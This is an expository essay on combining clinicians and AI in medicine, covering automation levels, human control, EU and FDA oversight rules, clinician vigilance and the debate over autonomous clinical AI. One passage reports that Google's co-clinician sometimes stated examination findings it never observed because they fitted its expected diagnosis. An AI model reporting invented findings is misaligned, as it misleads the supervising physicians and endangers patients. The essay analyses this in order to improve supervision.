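Zöller and colleagues attribute the gains to physicians and models making different errors. Depending on the model, it left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician included it in 30% to 38% of those cases, often in first place. The models were more likely to share wrong answers with one another than with physicians, so a second model was less useful as a check than one would expect from its accuracy. People also share errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who diagnosed cancer without AI were right 67.8% of the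 time on average. Majority voting raised accuracy to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if the participants' errors had been independent.

The study combined answers after they had been collected, and no physician used the pooled list to treat a patient. As in the chatbot trials, the cases were written summaries, and the platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases to routine or very rare ones. Zöller and colleagues say the gains are probably an upper limit for clinical practice. Newer models may reduce the gains further, since physicians added least to the most accurate model. The weights would also need updating whenever a model changed.

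Asking several physicians about every patient would be expensive. In a cheaper method, called a "hybrid confirmation tree", one clinician and an AI judge the case independently, and a second clinician gives an opinion only if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with showing people the AI's advice and reported that combining independent judgements improved accuracy.

In the first worked example, the clinician and the AI were both right in 70 cases out of 100, and exactly one was right in 25. If the second clinician chooses correctly in a share q of those 25 cases, the total correct is 70 + 25q, so q has to exceed 60% to beat the AI's 85%. A second clinician who always sided with the AI would reach exactly 60% and add nothing, so hiding which answer came from the machine would be sensible.

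## Combining high automation with strong human control

A rule can assign each case to a person or a machine without ensuring that people can still direct or correct the machine on the cases it handles. For decades, engineers assumed that more automation meant less human control.

### From a single scale to two dimensions

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out this assumption in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. They ranked automation on ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave the scale its best-known form in 2000. Here are six of its levels, applied to antibiotics for suspected sepsis:

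| Level | What the computer does | With suspected sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The doctor reads the chart and decides |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The software proposes an antibiotic |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The software sends the order once the doctor signs it |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The software sends the order after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it |
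| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The software sends the order and notifies the doctor |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The software sends the order, and the doctor has no say |

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. A sepsis alert, for example, might gather and analyse data without human help but leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor. Within any one stage, though, more automation meant less human control in their model.

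Ben Shneiderman challenged this in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which treats automation and human control as separate dimensions. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, yet the photographer still chooses the picture, sees a preview and can change the settings. Medical tools fall into all four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | A stethoscope: the clinician decides where to listen and what the sounds mean | An automated insulin pump: software adjusts the dose every few minutes, and the wearer can see the readings, change settings and suspend delivery |
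| Low human control | A morphine drip at a fixed rate: it does not adapt, and the patient cannot adjust it | An implanted defibrillator: it detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds |

The insulin pump does far more by itself than the drip and also gives the patient more control, so more automation does not have to mean less control. Low control isn't always a fault, either, because a patient who had to approve the defibrillator's shock might already be unconscious.

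For a single action, more automation still means less human control, since the pump either changes the dose without approval or waits for it. In Shneiderman's framework, automation and human control can both be high because people also exercise control before the action, by setting goals and limits, and afterwards, by reviewing results and changing or stopping the system. But the framework has no agreed measure of control, so a manufacturer could claim high automation and high human control for almost any system that can be switched off.

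### What a person needs in order to have control

Control has at least five working parts, and each can fail by itself:

| Part | What the design must supply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the system did | A record of its inputs, outputs and actions | A neat summary leaves out a step that went wrong |
| Understanding why | Reasons that the clinician can check against the patient | The stated reason is plausible but did not produce the output |
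| Time to judge | A workload and a delay that allow checking | The next case arrives before the clinician has checked this one |
| Authority to overrule | An easy way to reject the output, and protection for those who use it | Managers treat every disagreement as a mistake |
| A way to stop | A switch that staff can reach, and another way to do the work | Nobody remembers how to work without the system |

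A clinician needs all five at once. If a hospital gives a doctor 120 drafted messages to approve in an hour, the doctor has 30 seconds for each, so full authority to reject them makes little difference.

How much a clinician needs to understand about a tool depends on what other people have already checked. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, point out that doctors use MRI scanners safely without understanding the physics. They can do so because manufacturers, regulators and technical staff take responsibility for making the scanners work. Similarly, knowing which patients an AI tool handles badly may be more useful to a doctor than knowing how it calculates a score. But someone has to test the tool to find this out, because the doctor cannot work it out from one case.

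### Supporting reasoning instead of supplying answers

Most decision-support software gives the clinician an answer to accept or reject. Sokol and colleagues argue that "decision support" is the wrong name for this, because "ready-made conclusions" compete with the clinician's judgement.

They trace the problem to how developers build the software. Developers can easily measure whether a model reproduces doctors' past decisions, but find it hard to specify what would help a doctor think. They therefore train models to do the doctor's job, which leaves explaining the answer as the only support the software can offer. The models can also learn doctors' mistakes, including those caused by premature closure (settling on a diagnosis before considering enough evidence).

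A model trained this way may also predict the wrong thing. Two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, can have the same measurements at noon. A model that uses only those measurements gives both the same prediction, though the first may soon need intensive care and the second may be ready to go home. This matters especially in sepsis, where doctors look for a change in the patient's condition.

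Sokol and colleagues want software to help with the steps of reasoning instead. One method is cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement by prompting the clinician to consider a competing diagnosis or a finding that does not fit. Another is mental simulation, where the software projects how the patient might do under different assumptions. For example, a doctor may not yet know if a feverish infant's blood culture will grow bacteria. The software could show the likely course with each result, with antibiotics started now or later, and the doctor could look for a plan that works for either result.

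They would allow automation for well-defined tasks in stable settings. They distinguish it from "assistance", where people accept or reject an output, and "augmentation", where software supports their thinking. This use of "augmentation" is narrower than HM > H because it describes the design, not the result. Bühler, Höllt and colleagues (2024), in *AI-in-the-loop*, make a similar distinction for software that displays complex biomedical data. They want AI to work inside a process that the expert directs, because a general-purpose AI could reduce the expert's role to approving or rejecting results.

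The article by Sokol and colleagues is a perspective without trial data, and its proposal has problems. A projected course of illness is also a machine's conclusion, and a doctor can anchor on it as easily as on a diagnosis. Comparing several projections takes time that doctors often lack. Withholding the AI's answer is also a disadvantage where the AI is more accurate than the doctor. In four of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians already rejected most of the AI's useful corrections.

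The argument is strongest for problems like sepsis in children, where experts disagree about the diagnosis and the best treatment, so a single confident answer is misleading. It is much weaker for reading mammograms, where the question is narrow and later tests usually reveal the answer.

### How clinicians used a sepsis system in 2018 and 2019

Clinicians do not always see a machine's conclusion as competition. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at an American hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All had used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) for at least six months. TREWS estimates the risk of sepsis from the hospital record.

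When TREWS raised an alert, it prompted the physician to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrived. The alert page listed the measurements behind the alert and starred the most influential ones. Clinicians had little time to study these details. Most could not say how TREWS differed from the simpler alert it had replaced, and some wrongly thought it only checked whether measurements had passed fixed thresholds.

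The clinicians trusted the system anyway because they had watched it work on many patients, heard colleagues recommend it, read about its validation and questioned its developers. They called it a "second pair of eyes" and said that they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it. They also valued what they learned at the bedside because, as one emergency physician said, the system "can't help you with what it can't see".

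After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. Clinicians could then examine the patient and check whether the alert made sense. This choice probably gave them more control than the stars did. In return, the hospital gave up some early warning of a disease in which hours can matter.

Data from five hospitals over two years suggest that clinicians did use their authority. Staff evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, though only 53% within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated, so they did not agree with every alert. The figures do not show how many of the unconfirmed alerts were correct.

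The interviews are weaker evidence about how much the alerts influenced physicians. Physicians said that an alert could make them think of another diagnosis without "swaying" them, but people are poor at recognizing their own automation bias. Henry and colleagues also studied one hospital that had adopted the system unusually well. One of the researchers, Suchi Saria, founded Bayesian Health, a company that develops such systems. TREWS monitored patients for one disease and had no conversational interface, so the findings may not apply to a language model that can generate arguments for its conclusions.

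Several clinicians worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. Others feared that regulators would use such systems to standardize treatment even when the clinician disagreed. Clinicians could then still press the dismiss button, but doing so could get them into trouble. Sokol and colleagues note a related worry that overruling an AI with a reputation for outperforming experts could come to count as malpractice.

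### The AI co-clinician

Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, a research system announced in April 2026, does much more than an alert because it talks to the patient. In *AI co-clinician*, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe the aim as "triadic care", in which the AI helps patients under a physician's authority. In Shneiderman's terms, they want high automation and high human control. They say the system is not yet intended for diagnosis or treatment.

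*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two programs to conduct video consultations. The Talker speaks with the patient and has to reply quickly. The Clinical Planner has more time to reason, so it tracks symptoms and possible diagnoses and tells the Talker what to ask or examine next. The study found that the system scored lower in every area without the Planner. But the Planner is also software, so its supervision of the Talker is a technical safeguard and does not increase human control.

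The co-clinician can also answer doctors' questions. In a test with 98 realistic primary-care questions, it made a critical error on one. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, physicians who did not know which system had written each answer preferred the co-clinician to an existing clinical AI tool by 67 to 26, and to GPT-5.4 with web search by 63 to 30.

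It did less well with patients. Shah and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, and ten resident physicians played the patients and scored each consultation. The co-clinician and a group of three primary-care physicians each held 30 consultations:

| Share of points on checklists for each case | AI co-clinician | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how urgently the patient needs care | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Communication and counselling | 75.0% | 91.7% |
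| Treatment steps | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Spotting warning signs | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Physical examination by video | 51.5% | 73.2% |

Karthikesalingam and colleagues report that the AI matched or exceeded the physicians in 68 of 140 areas, but Shah and colleagues report that it did better in only 19, tied in 49 and did worse in 72. The resident physicians knew when they were talking to a physician, which may have affected their scores.

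The most worrying error for a supervisor was what Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion", in which the AI sometimes reported examination findings that it had never seen or heard but that fitted its expected diagnosis. In a case of pancreatitis, for example, it inferred a particular kind of abdominal tenderness without asking the questions needed to establish it. A physician who read only a summary would find the invented sign convincing because it supports the diagnosis.

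The study measured how well the AI performs alone, without a supervising physician. It therefore cannot show whether a physician would catch the AI's errors, and triadic care remains a hypothesis.

A newer Google system has also weakened one of the arguments for supervision. In August 2026, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, compared AMIE (Video) with ten primary-care physicians on 100 scenarios with professional actors. Other physicians scored the consultations:

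| | AMIE (Video) | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist points overall | 83% | 68% |
| Correct first diagnosis | 91% | 77% |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Average length of consultation | 8.9 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The scenarios, physicians and raters differed from those in the co-clinician study, so comparing the two sets of scores does not measure progress. The physicians kept their cameras off and often asked questions when they could have guided an examination, perhaps out of habit from seeing patients in person. AMIE also had serious gaps. In one consultation, it did not notice that the actor moved the wrong knee, and in separate automated tests it scored only 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes.

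Karthikesalingam and colleagues concluded from the physicians' higher scores that such systems are currently best used to support practitioners. That reason no longer applies if the AI scores higher, as AMIE did in its simulation. Supervision would then need a different justification, such as information the AI lacks or the patient's wish for someone accountable.

Supervision would also need a practical method. Watching a full nine-minute recording would take a physician about as long as seeing the patient, but a physician who read only a summary would miss the invented findings. Shah and colleagues recommend that systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred, and keep time-stamped records of the evidence. A supervisor could then watch the few seconds of video behind the most important finding. This looks like the most promising way to supervise many consultations,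 but neither study tested it.

### Two legal tests of control

European and American law both consider whether a person can check what software does, but for different purposes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a requirement for high-risk systems. As enacted, these include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body, though the requirement does not yet apply to them. The manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

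- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The list covers four of the five components of control but omits the fifth, time. The article sets no minimum time per case, though a court could reasonably decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in ten seconds per case.

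In American law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a health professional can check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

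To support independent review under the FDA's current guidance, revised in January 2026, the software or its labelling should describe in plain language the data the software needs, how it reaches a recommendation and how the developer validated it. The FDA also considers urgency, because a clinician who must act at once has no time for this review. The American test deals with time more directly than Article 14 does.

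A mammogram reader fails the test because it analyses images, and a sepsis alert will usually fail because the decision is urgent. A system like the co-clinician fails when it advises patients directly. Software that comments on a doctor's notes during a routine visit might pass. If software fails, the FDA can regulate it as a device, but failing does not ban it.

The American test lets the clinician's review replace the regulator's, whereas Article 14 requires human oversight in addition to regulation. Patients in the United States therefore depend more on whether the clinician's review works. The 2026 revision also relaxed an earlier FDA position against software that gives a single recommendation. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A single recommendation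 is the kind of ready-made conclusion that Sokol and colleagues criticize.

Article 14 and the American condition both concern what the design allows a person to do. Neither requires the manufacturer to show how often clinicians catch the software's errors. Clinicians may catch far fewer errors than the design allows, as when those in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues followed a biased model whose advice they were free to reject.

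### Whether people can stay vigilant

The main objection to human control as a safeguard is that people are bad at watching for rare errors. Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask them to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Because the operators no longer do the task every day, they lose the skills they need in an emergency. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour.

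Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter applied the argument to medicine in a 2024 JAMA article on the limits of clinician vigilance. They warned that hospitals were relying on clinicians to catch AI errors, although people tend to stop checking a system that is usually right.

The objection grows stronger as AI improves. Suppose clinicians reviewing an AI's output catch half of its errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, they correct 25 errors and introduce about 10. If it is wrong in only 10, they correct 5 and still introduce about 10. Review then makes the results worse, unless the errors clinicians catch are more serious than those they add.

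Even useful review can take a lot of time. At the detection rate and reading speed in the PRAIM study, radiologists spent more than 80 hours reading examinations tagged as normal for each cancer they found among them. That might still be worthwhile for a cancer that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it is hard to imagine anyone staying alert throughout.

People can control a highly automated system without watching it constantly. The wearer of an insulin pump sets limits and responds to alarms, and a hospital could similarly cap the doses that software may order, review a sample of cases and switch the system off if results worsen. However, sampling is slow to find uncommon faults. If a system handles 1,000 cases a week and a fault affects 1% of them, a hospital that reviews ten random cases a week will find the fault about once every ten weeks, after it has affected about 100 patients. Limits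 and alarms therefore have to catch the most dangerous errors as they happen.

Designers can also give the reviewer a more active task. TREWS prompted physicians to choose between three responses, and cognitive forcing prompts them to consider an alternative. This probably helps, but clinicians can learn to click through prompts automatically.

Deferral addresses the problem differently, by sending clinicians cases in which errors are common enough to be worth looking for. It does not catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence, because those cases never reach the clinician.

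Hospitals could also adapt a method from airport security, where software inserts fake images of weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. A hospital could insert wrong AI outputs into a clinician's queue and reveal each one before it could affect a patient. This would take time and careful safeguards, but it would measure how often clinicians catch AI errors, which the legal tests leave out. If clinicians missed most of the planted errors, the hospital would know that it could not rely on their sign-off to protect patients.

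## The case for AI that acts without a clinician

A hospital might get better results by leaving clinicians out of the decision if they miss many of an AI's errors and add some of their own. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made this case in August 2026 in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA opinion article.

### The argument and its authors

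Emanuel and colleagues argue in four steps:

1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: drawing relevant information out of a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving rapidly while physicians who rely on it lose skills.
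3. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, it is also better than people working with AI. Human review is then "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".
4. Autonomous AI that is better than physicians will therefore probably be ready for real use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

In the notation used so far, evidence for the first step (M > H) is not evidence for the third (M > HM).

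According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), those who make this argument exempt radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the two still work best together. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they also exclude cognitive work tied to physical procedures, such as surgery and childbirth, which robots cannot yet perform alone.

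Three of the four authors have financial interests in the field. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI and has a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, is also a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The fourth author, Baker-Butler, is a research fellow at the same university.

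These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose, but they don't make the argument wrong. The AMA, which opposes the argument, represents physicians whose work is at stake. Emanuel came to the view late. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that for years he dismissed Vinod Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035. Vinay Prasad, a physician who noted how angrily colleagues had reacted, called the central claim "absolutely possible".

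### Four comparisons with physicians

Much of the case that AI can outperform physicians rests on four recent studies. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes two of them, one on MIRA, a system developed at TUD Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, and one on a text-based version of Google's AMIE. The third tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, and its figures below come from Medical Economics, which took them from the JAMA article. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes the fourth, in which Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the notes of emergency patients in Boston.

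| System | Cases | Compared with | Result | Did the AI treat real patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 311 emergency cases rebuilt from hospital records | Four specialists | Correct diagnosis in 87.8%, against 78.1% | No, another AI played the patient |
| AMIE | 100 cases, each over several visits | 21 primary-care physicians | Appropriate plan at the first visit in 95%, against 72% | No, actors played the patients by text |
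| MAI-DxO | 56 difficult cases | Physicians without colleagues, textbooks or internet | Correct diagnosis about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | No, it worked on case reports |
| o1-preview | 76 emergency cases | Two attending physicians | Exact or very close diagnosis in 67%, against 55% and 50% | No, it read real patients' notes |

MIRA did the widest range of work. Inside a simulated hospital record, it took histories, ordered and interpreted tests, and wrote treatment plans that included prescriptions and admissions. Specialists who did not know whether a plan came from MIRA or a physician found no dangerous drug interactions, and MIRA missed no patient who needed admission. It recommended care that departed from best practice for a small share of patients. Its accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia, which the physicians also found hard.

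The simulated patient in that study could only give information from the medical record. Real clinicians had already decided what to ask and what to write down, so part of the diagnostic work was done before MIRA started. MIRA's developers also could not rule out that the underlying models had been trained on the public dataset. The physicians came from German emergency departments, which work differently from the American one that produced the records.

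AMIE's advantage depends partly on how the raters defined a good plan. They judged plans against British clinical guidelines, and one of AMIE's two components checks each case against guidelines. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh who was not involved in the study, said many of the gains came from the precision and completeness of the plans, not clear differences in clinical correctness. Completeness matters because a forgotten follow-up test can harm a patient, but a hospital could also get it from software that checks a physician's plan.

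MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and watching the cost. It asks for one piece of information at a time, which is closer to clinical practice than reading a finished summary. However, a physician with a baffling case would normally look things up or call a specialist, and physicians in the study could do neither. The cases were all hard ones from published reports, so they can't show how many unnecessary investigations the system would order for the many people with nothing serious.

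The Boston study comes closest to ordinary care because its notes were as messy as real ones. But the study is small. The model's 67% of 76 cases is 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians, and two physicians can't represent the whole profession. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, senior co-author Adam Rodman says the model reaches the highest levels of human diagnostic performance and suggests it could help physicians with emergency triage. Jakob Kather, whose group co-developed MIRA, told the Financial Times that ultimate responsibility "will always remain with the physicians". Neither Rodman nor Kather draws the same conclusion as Emanuel and colleagues.

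John Whyte of the AMA objected that many of the studies behind the JAMA article are unblinded simulations and that not all of them support its thesis. The cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of the evidence is simulated. They blame a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment, which limits how far anyone can test AI alone on real patients. That explains the gap, but the evidence is still missing, and researchers can learn a good deal without new rules by running an AI alongside normal care and hiding its answers, as they did with Google's mammography software at 12 British sites.

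The age of the models supports Emanuel and colleagues' case. MIRA used GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE used Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since superseded. When Google's researchers applied AMIE's specialized design to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lost most of its advantage because the newer model did nearly as well without it. Emanuel replied to Whyte that fewer than four years had passed since ChatGPT's release and that the forecast concerns the next four. A better model makes a good result in the clinic more likely, but it does not show that results from simulation transfer there.

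The physicians had no help from the AI in any of the four comparisons. The results therefore support the claim that AI alone outperforms physicians alone (M > H) on the cases tested, but leave open whether it outperforms physicians who use AI (M > HM).

### Whether patients can give the AI what it needs

Whyte also doubted that patients could get good answers from a chatbot. TecnoAndroid reports that he cited February 2026 research in which most patients failed to communicate effectively with language models. This is almost certainly the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues in Nature Medicine, which is also central to Wachter's (2026) *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, had cited the study against the JAMA article and then published a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler.

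Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently the person needed care. Some participants used chatbots, and others used their usual sources. When the chatbots received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than those using their usual sources.

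Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the study tested the wrong thing. The participants were describing someone else's symptoms, not their own. One reported "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a bad headache, which left out a sign of a possible brain haemorrhage. They argue that a real patient would have said it was the worst headache and repeated this when questioned. They add that AMIE was better than physicians at drawing out information in an earlier study of 159 simulated consultations. Specialists rated its questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for the physicians.

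The first reply is fair, but it counts against the second, because AMIE's patients were actors who didn't have the illness they described either. A more useful difference may be that AMIE's developers built it to take a history, whereas an ordinary chatbot may simply answer the question it receives. If so, Bean and colleagues showed that a general chatbot is a poor way to deliver medical knowledge to the public, but left open how well a system built to ask questions would do.

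The best evidence in the reply is Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real patient visits to a US virtual urgent-care service. An AI interviewed each patient by text and recommended a diagnosis and treatment before the physician took over. Reviewers later rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67%. Because the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations, Emanuel and Baker-Butler treat this as a case of AI alone outperforming a physician with AI.

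The study is weaker evidence than it appears because it did not establish whether the physicians had looked at the recommendations, so some may have been working without AI. In Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a critic notes that what appears to be the same study covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and that the reviewers knew which answers came from the AI. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. Clinicians have to take over those cases, so the service is an example of deferral. Even so, the study shows an AI gathering information directly from real patients and using it well, and Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy case into an accurate summary of the problem.

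### Whether better answers mean better care

Even if AI asks better questions and chooses better tests, patients may not end up healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* compares the JAMA article's evidence with decades of efforts to improve hospital quality. Those efforts separate the process of care, such as whether a patient got the recommended test, from the outcome, such as whether the patient recovered. Hospitals have often improved a process measure without improving the outcome, because the two were only loosely linked.

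Ranji's example is a randomized trial of a language model that advised clinicians in Kenyan primary care. Clinicians with the model recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often as it did without the model. Most of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite measure only the quality of decisions like these, not patient outcomes.

Clinicians decided whether to follow the advice, so the trial is not direct evidence against autonomous AI. Emanuel could reply that they failed to use some good advice. It is also possible that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician writes, which would leave little room for any adviser, human or machine, to improve outcomes. Either way, Ranji's demand for trials that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience is reasonable for a system that nobody will check.

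At least one autonomous system has come closer to passing such a test. In a 2023 randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those in standard care. The trial had only 32 participants, but they were real patients, and the right dose of insulin is much more closely tied to health than a well-written plan is.

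### When review starts to do harm

The third step of the argument rests on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse than AI alone when the AI was better than the people. Emanuel and colleagues suggest two causes. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine even after learning that it is more accurate. They report that about 75% of studies on the subject found it, and that it is strongest among experts. The other is loss of skill, for which they cite endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

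In an interview for Southwick's (2026) *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The better the AI, he said, the more likely a physician's correction is to be a mistake. A general rule extends the earlier example of reviewers who caught half of an AI's errors. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review raises accuracy only if:

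ec > (1 − e)w

With c at one half, the limit on w falls quickly:

| Accuracy of the AI | Share of correct answers the reviewer can wrongly change before review lowers accuracy |
|---|---|
| 87.8% (MIRA) | 6.9% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05%, or one in 2,000 |

If an AI were 99.9% accurate, almost any physician who reviewed its decisions would make them worse. None of the four systems came near that figure, and a careful reviewer could still improve somewhat on MIRA's accuracy. But review can also do harm when an AI is much less accurate. In the knee-scan data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the AI was right only 80% of the time, and clinicians still overruled it wrongly more often than correctly.

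The calculation treats all errors alike. A physician who wrongly orders 20 extra blood tests but stops one fatal prescription has made the decisions less accurate overall but has probably helped the patients. Emanuel's example would need figures on the severity of the errors as well as their number.

A larger gap in the argument is that "hybrid" can describe several arrangements. In nearly all the experiments behind the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. The results therefore provide little evidence about arrangements in which software refers selected cases to a clinician or a fixed rule pools independent opinions. When Zöller and colleagues pooled diagnoses, adding a physician's list of diagnoses to a language model's improved the result, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician. AI can therefore be better than people alone without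 being better than every combination of people and AI. Emanuel and colleagues have a good argument against letting a physician make the final decision on each case, but their argument for involving no physician is much weaker.

They also compare medicine with chess, where computers overtook the best human players and, by 2017, the best teams of people and computers. But both players in chess see the whole board. A clinician may notice things the system doesn't, such as the smell of alcohol or a frightened look at a spouse, and so can be useful even when less accurate than the system. The comparison will fit better as systems gain cameras and microphones, at least for tasks that don't require touch.

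The evidence that clinicians worsen AI's results is mixed. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* gives figures from Liu and colleagues' review of 52 clinical studies, which Emanuel and colleagues also cite. Clinicians with AI did 7 percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI pairs did better than both members working separately. A hospital would want to know whether its own clinicians are in that minority before letting AI act without them.

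### What physicians do besides deciding

Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform physicians when it has well-organized facts, and that physicians who intervene may get in the way. But he objects that diagnosing and choosing treatment are only part of a physician's job. He compares physicians to doormen. An automatic door can do only part of a doorman's job, because doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Physicians likewise break bad news and help people decide what they want. In a post quoted by The Medical Republic, Whyte also argued that Emanuel could be right about individual tasks but that medicine is more than a set of them.

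Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a physician in the loop, unlike keeping a doorman, can kill people. They write that American physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that studies find 15% to 35% of older people living at home take drugs unsuitable for their age. They compare a physician in the loop to a human driver with automatic safety features. By their figures, such drivers still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

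The physicians' errors are a serious matter, but we can't infer from their number how many errors an AI would make with the same patients. The comparison with Waymo also shows that medical AI, which has been tested mostly in simulations, still lacks a record from real patient care comparable to the one driverless cars have from public roads.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A physician can comfort a patient, explain a prognosis and help with a hard choice without having the power to overrule the AI's diagnosis. Wachter's point is therefore a good reason to keep physicians but a poor reason to have them check every decision. The rejoinder shows at most that physicians should give up certain decisions, and those who do could still be worth their cost. Wachter says that reasonable people can disagree about how much of medicine consists of comforting patients, explaining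 things to them and helping them choose.

Cost affects who would get such a physician. In his book *A Giant Leap*, Wachter expects AI-aided physicians to be the highest tier of care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". If Emanuel and colleagues are right, economy-class patients would get the more accurate diagnoses. Rajiva Gupta, a consultant in Gurgaon who wrote the second Hindustan Times article, warns India against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor, and wants AI to take on more clinical tasks only after it has been tested and audited on Indian patients. His warning is sound when AI would replace a doctor the patient could have seen. For someone who would otherwise see nobody, the AI only needs to be better than no care, a much lower standard than outperforming a physician.

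### Systems that already act alone

Autonomous clinical AI has been legal in the United States since 2018, when the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. The software screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. In the trial that supported the authorization, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

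The software decides alone only when it reports a normal result, because a specialist examines everyone it refers. If it misses a patient's disease, the next annual test should offer another chance to catch it, which may still come before serious damage. The software also checks for only one disease, so a normal result doesn't rule out others. These limits make the lack of clinician review tolerable, and many people with diabetes would otherwise go without the test.

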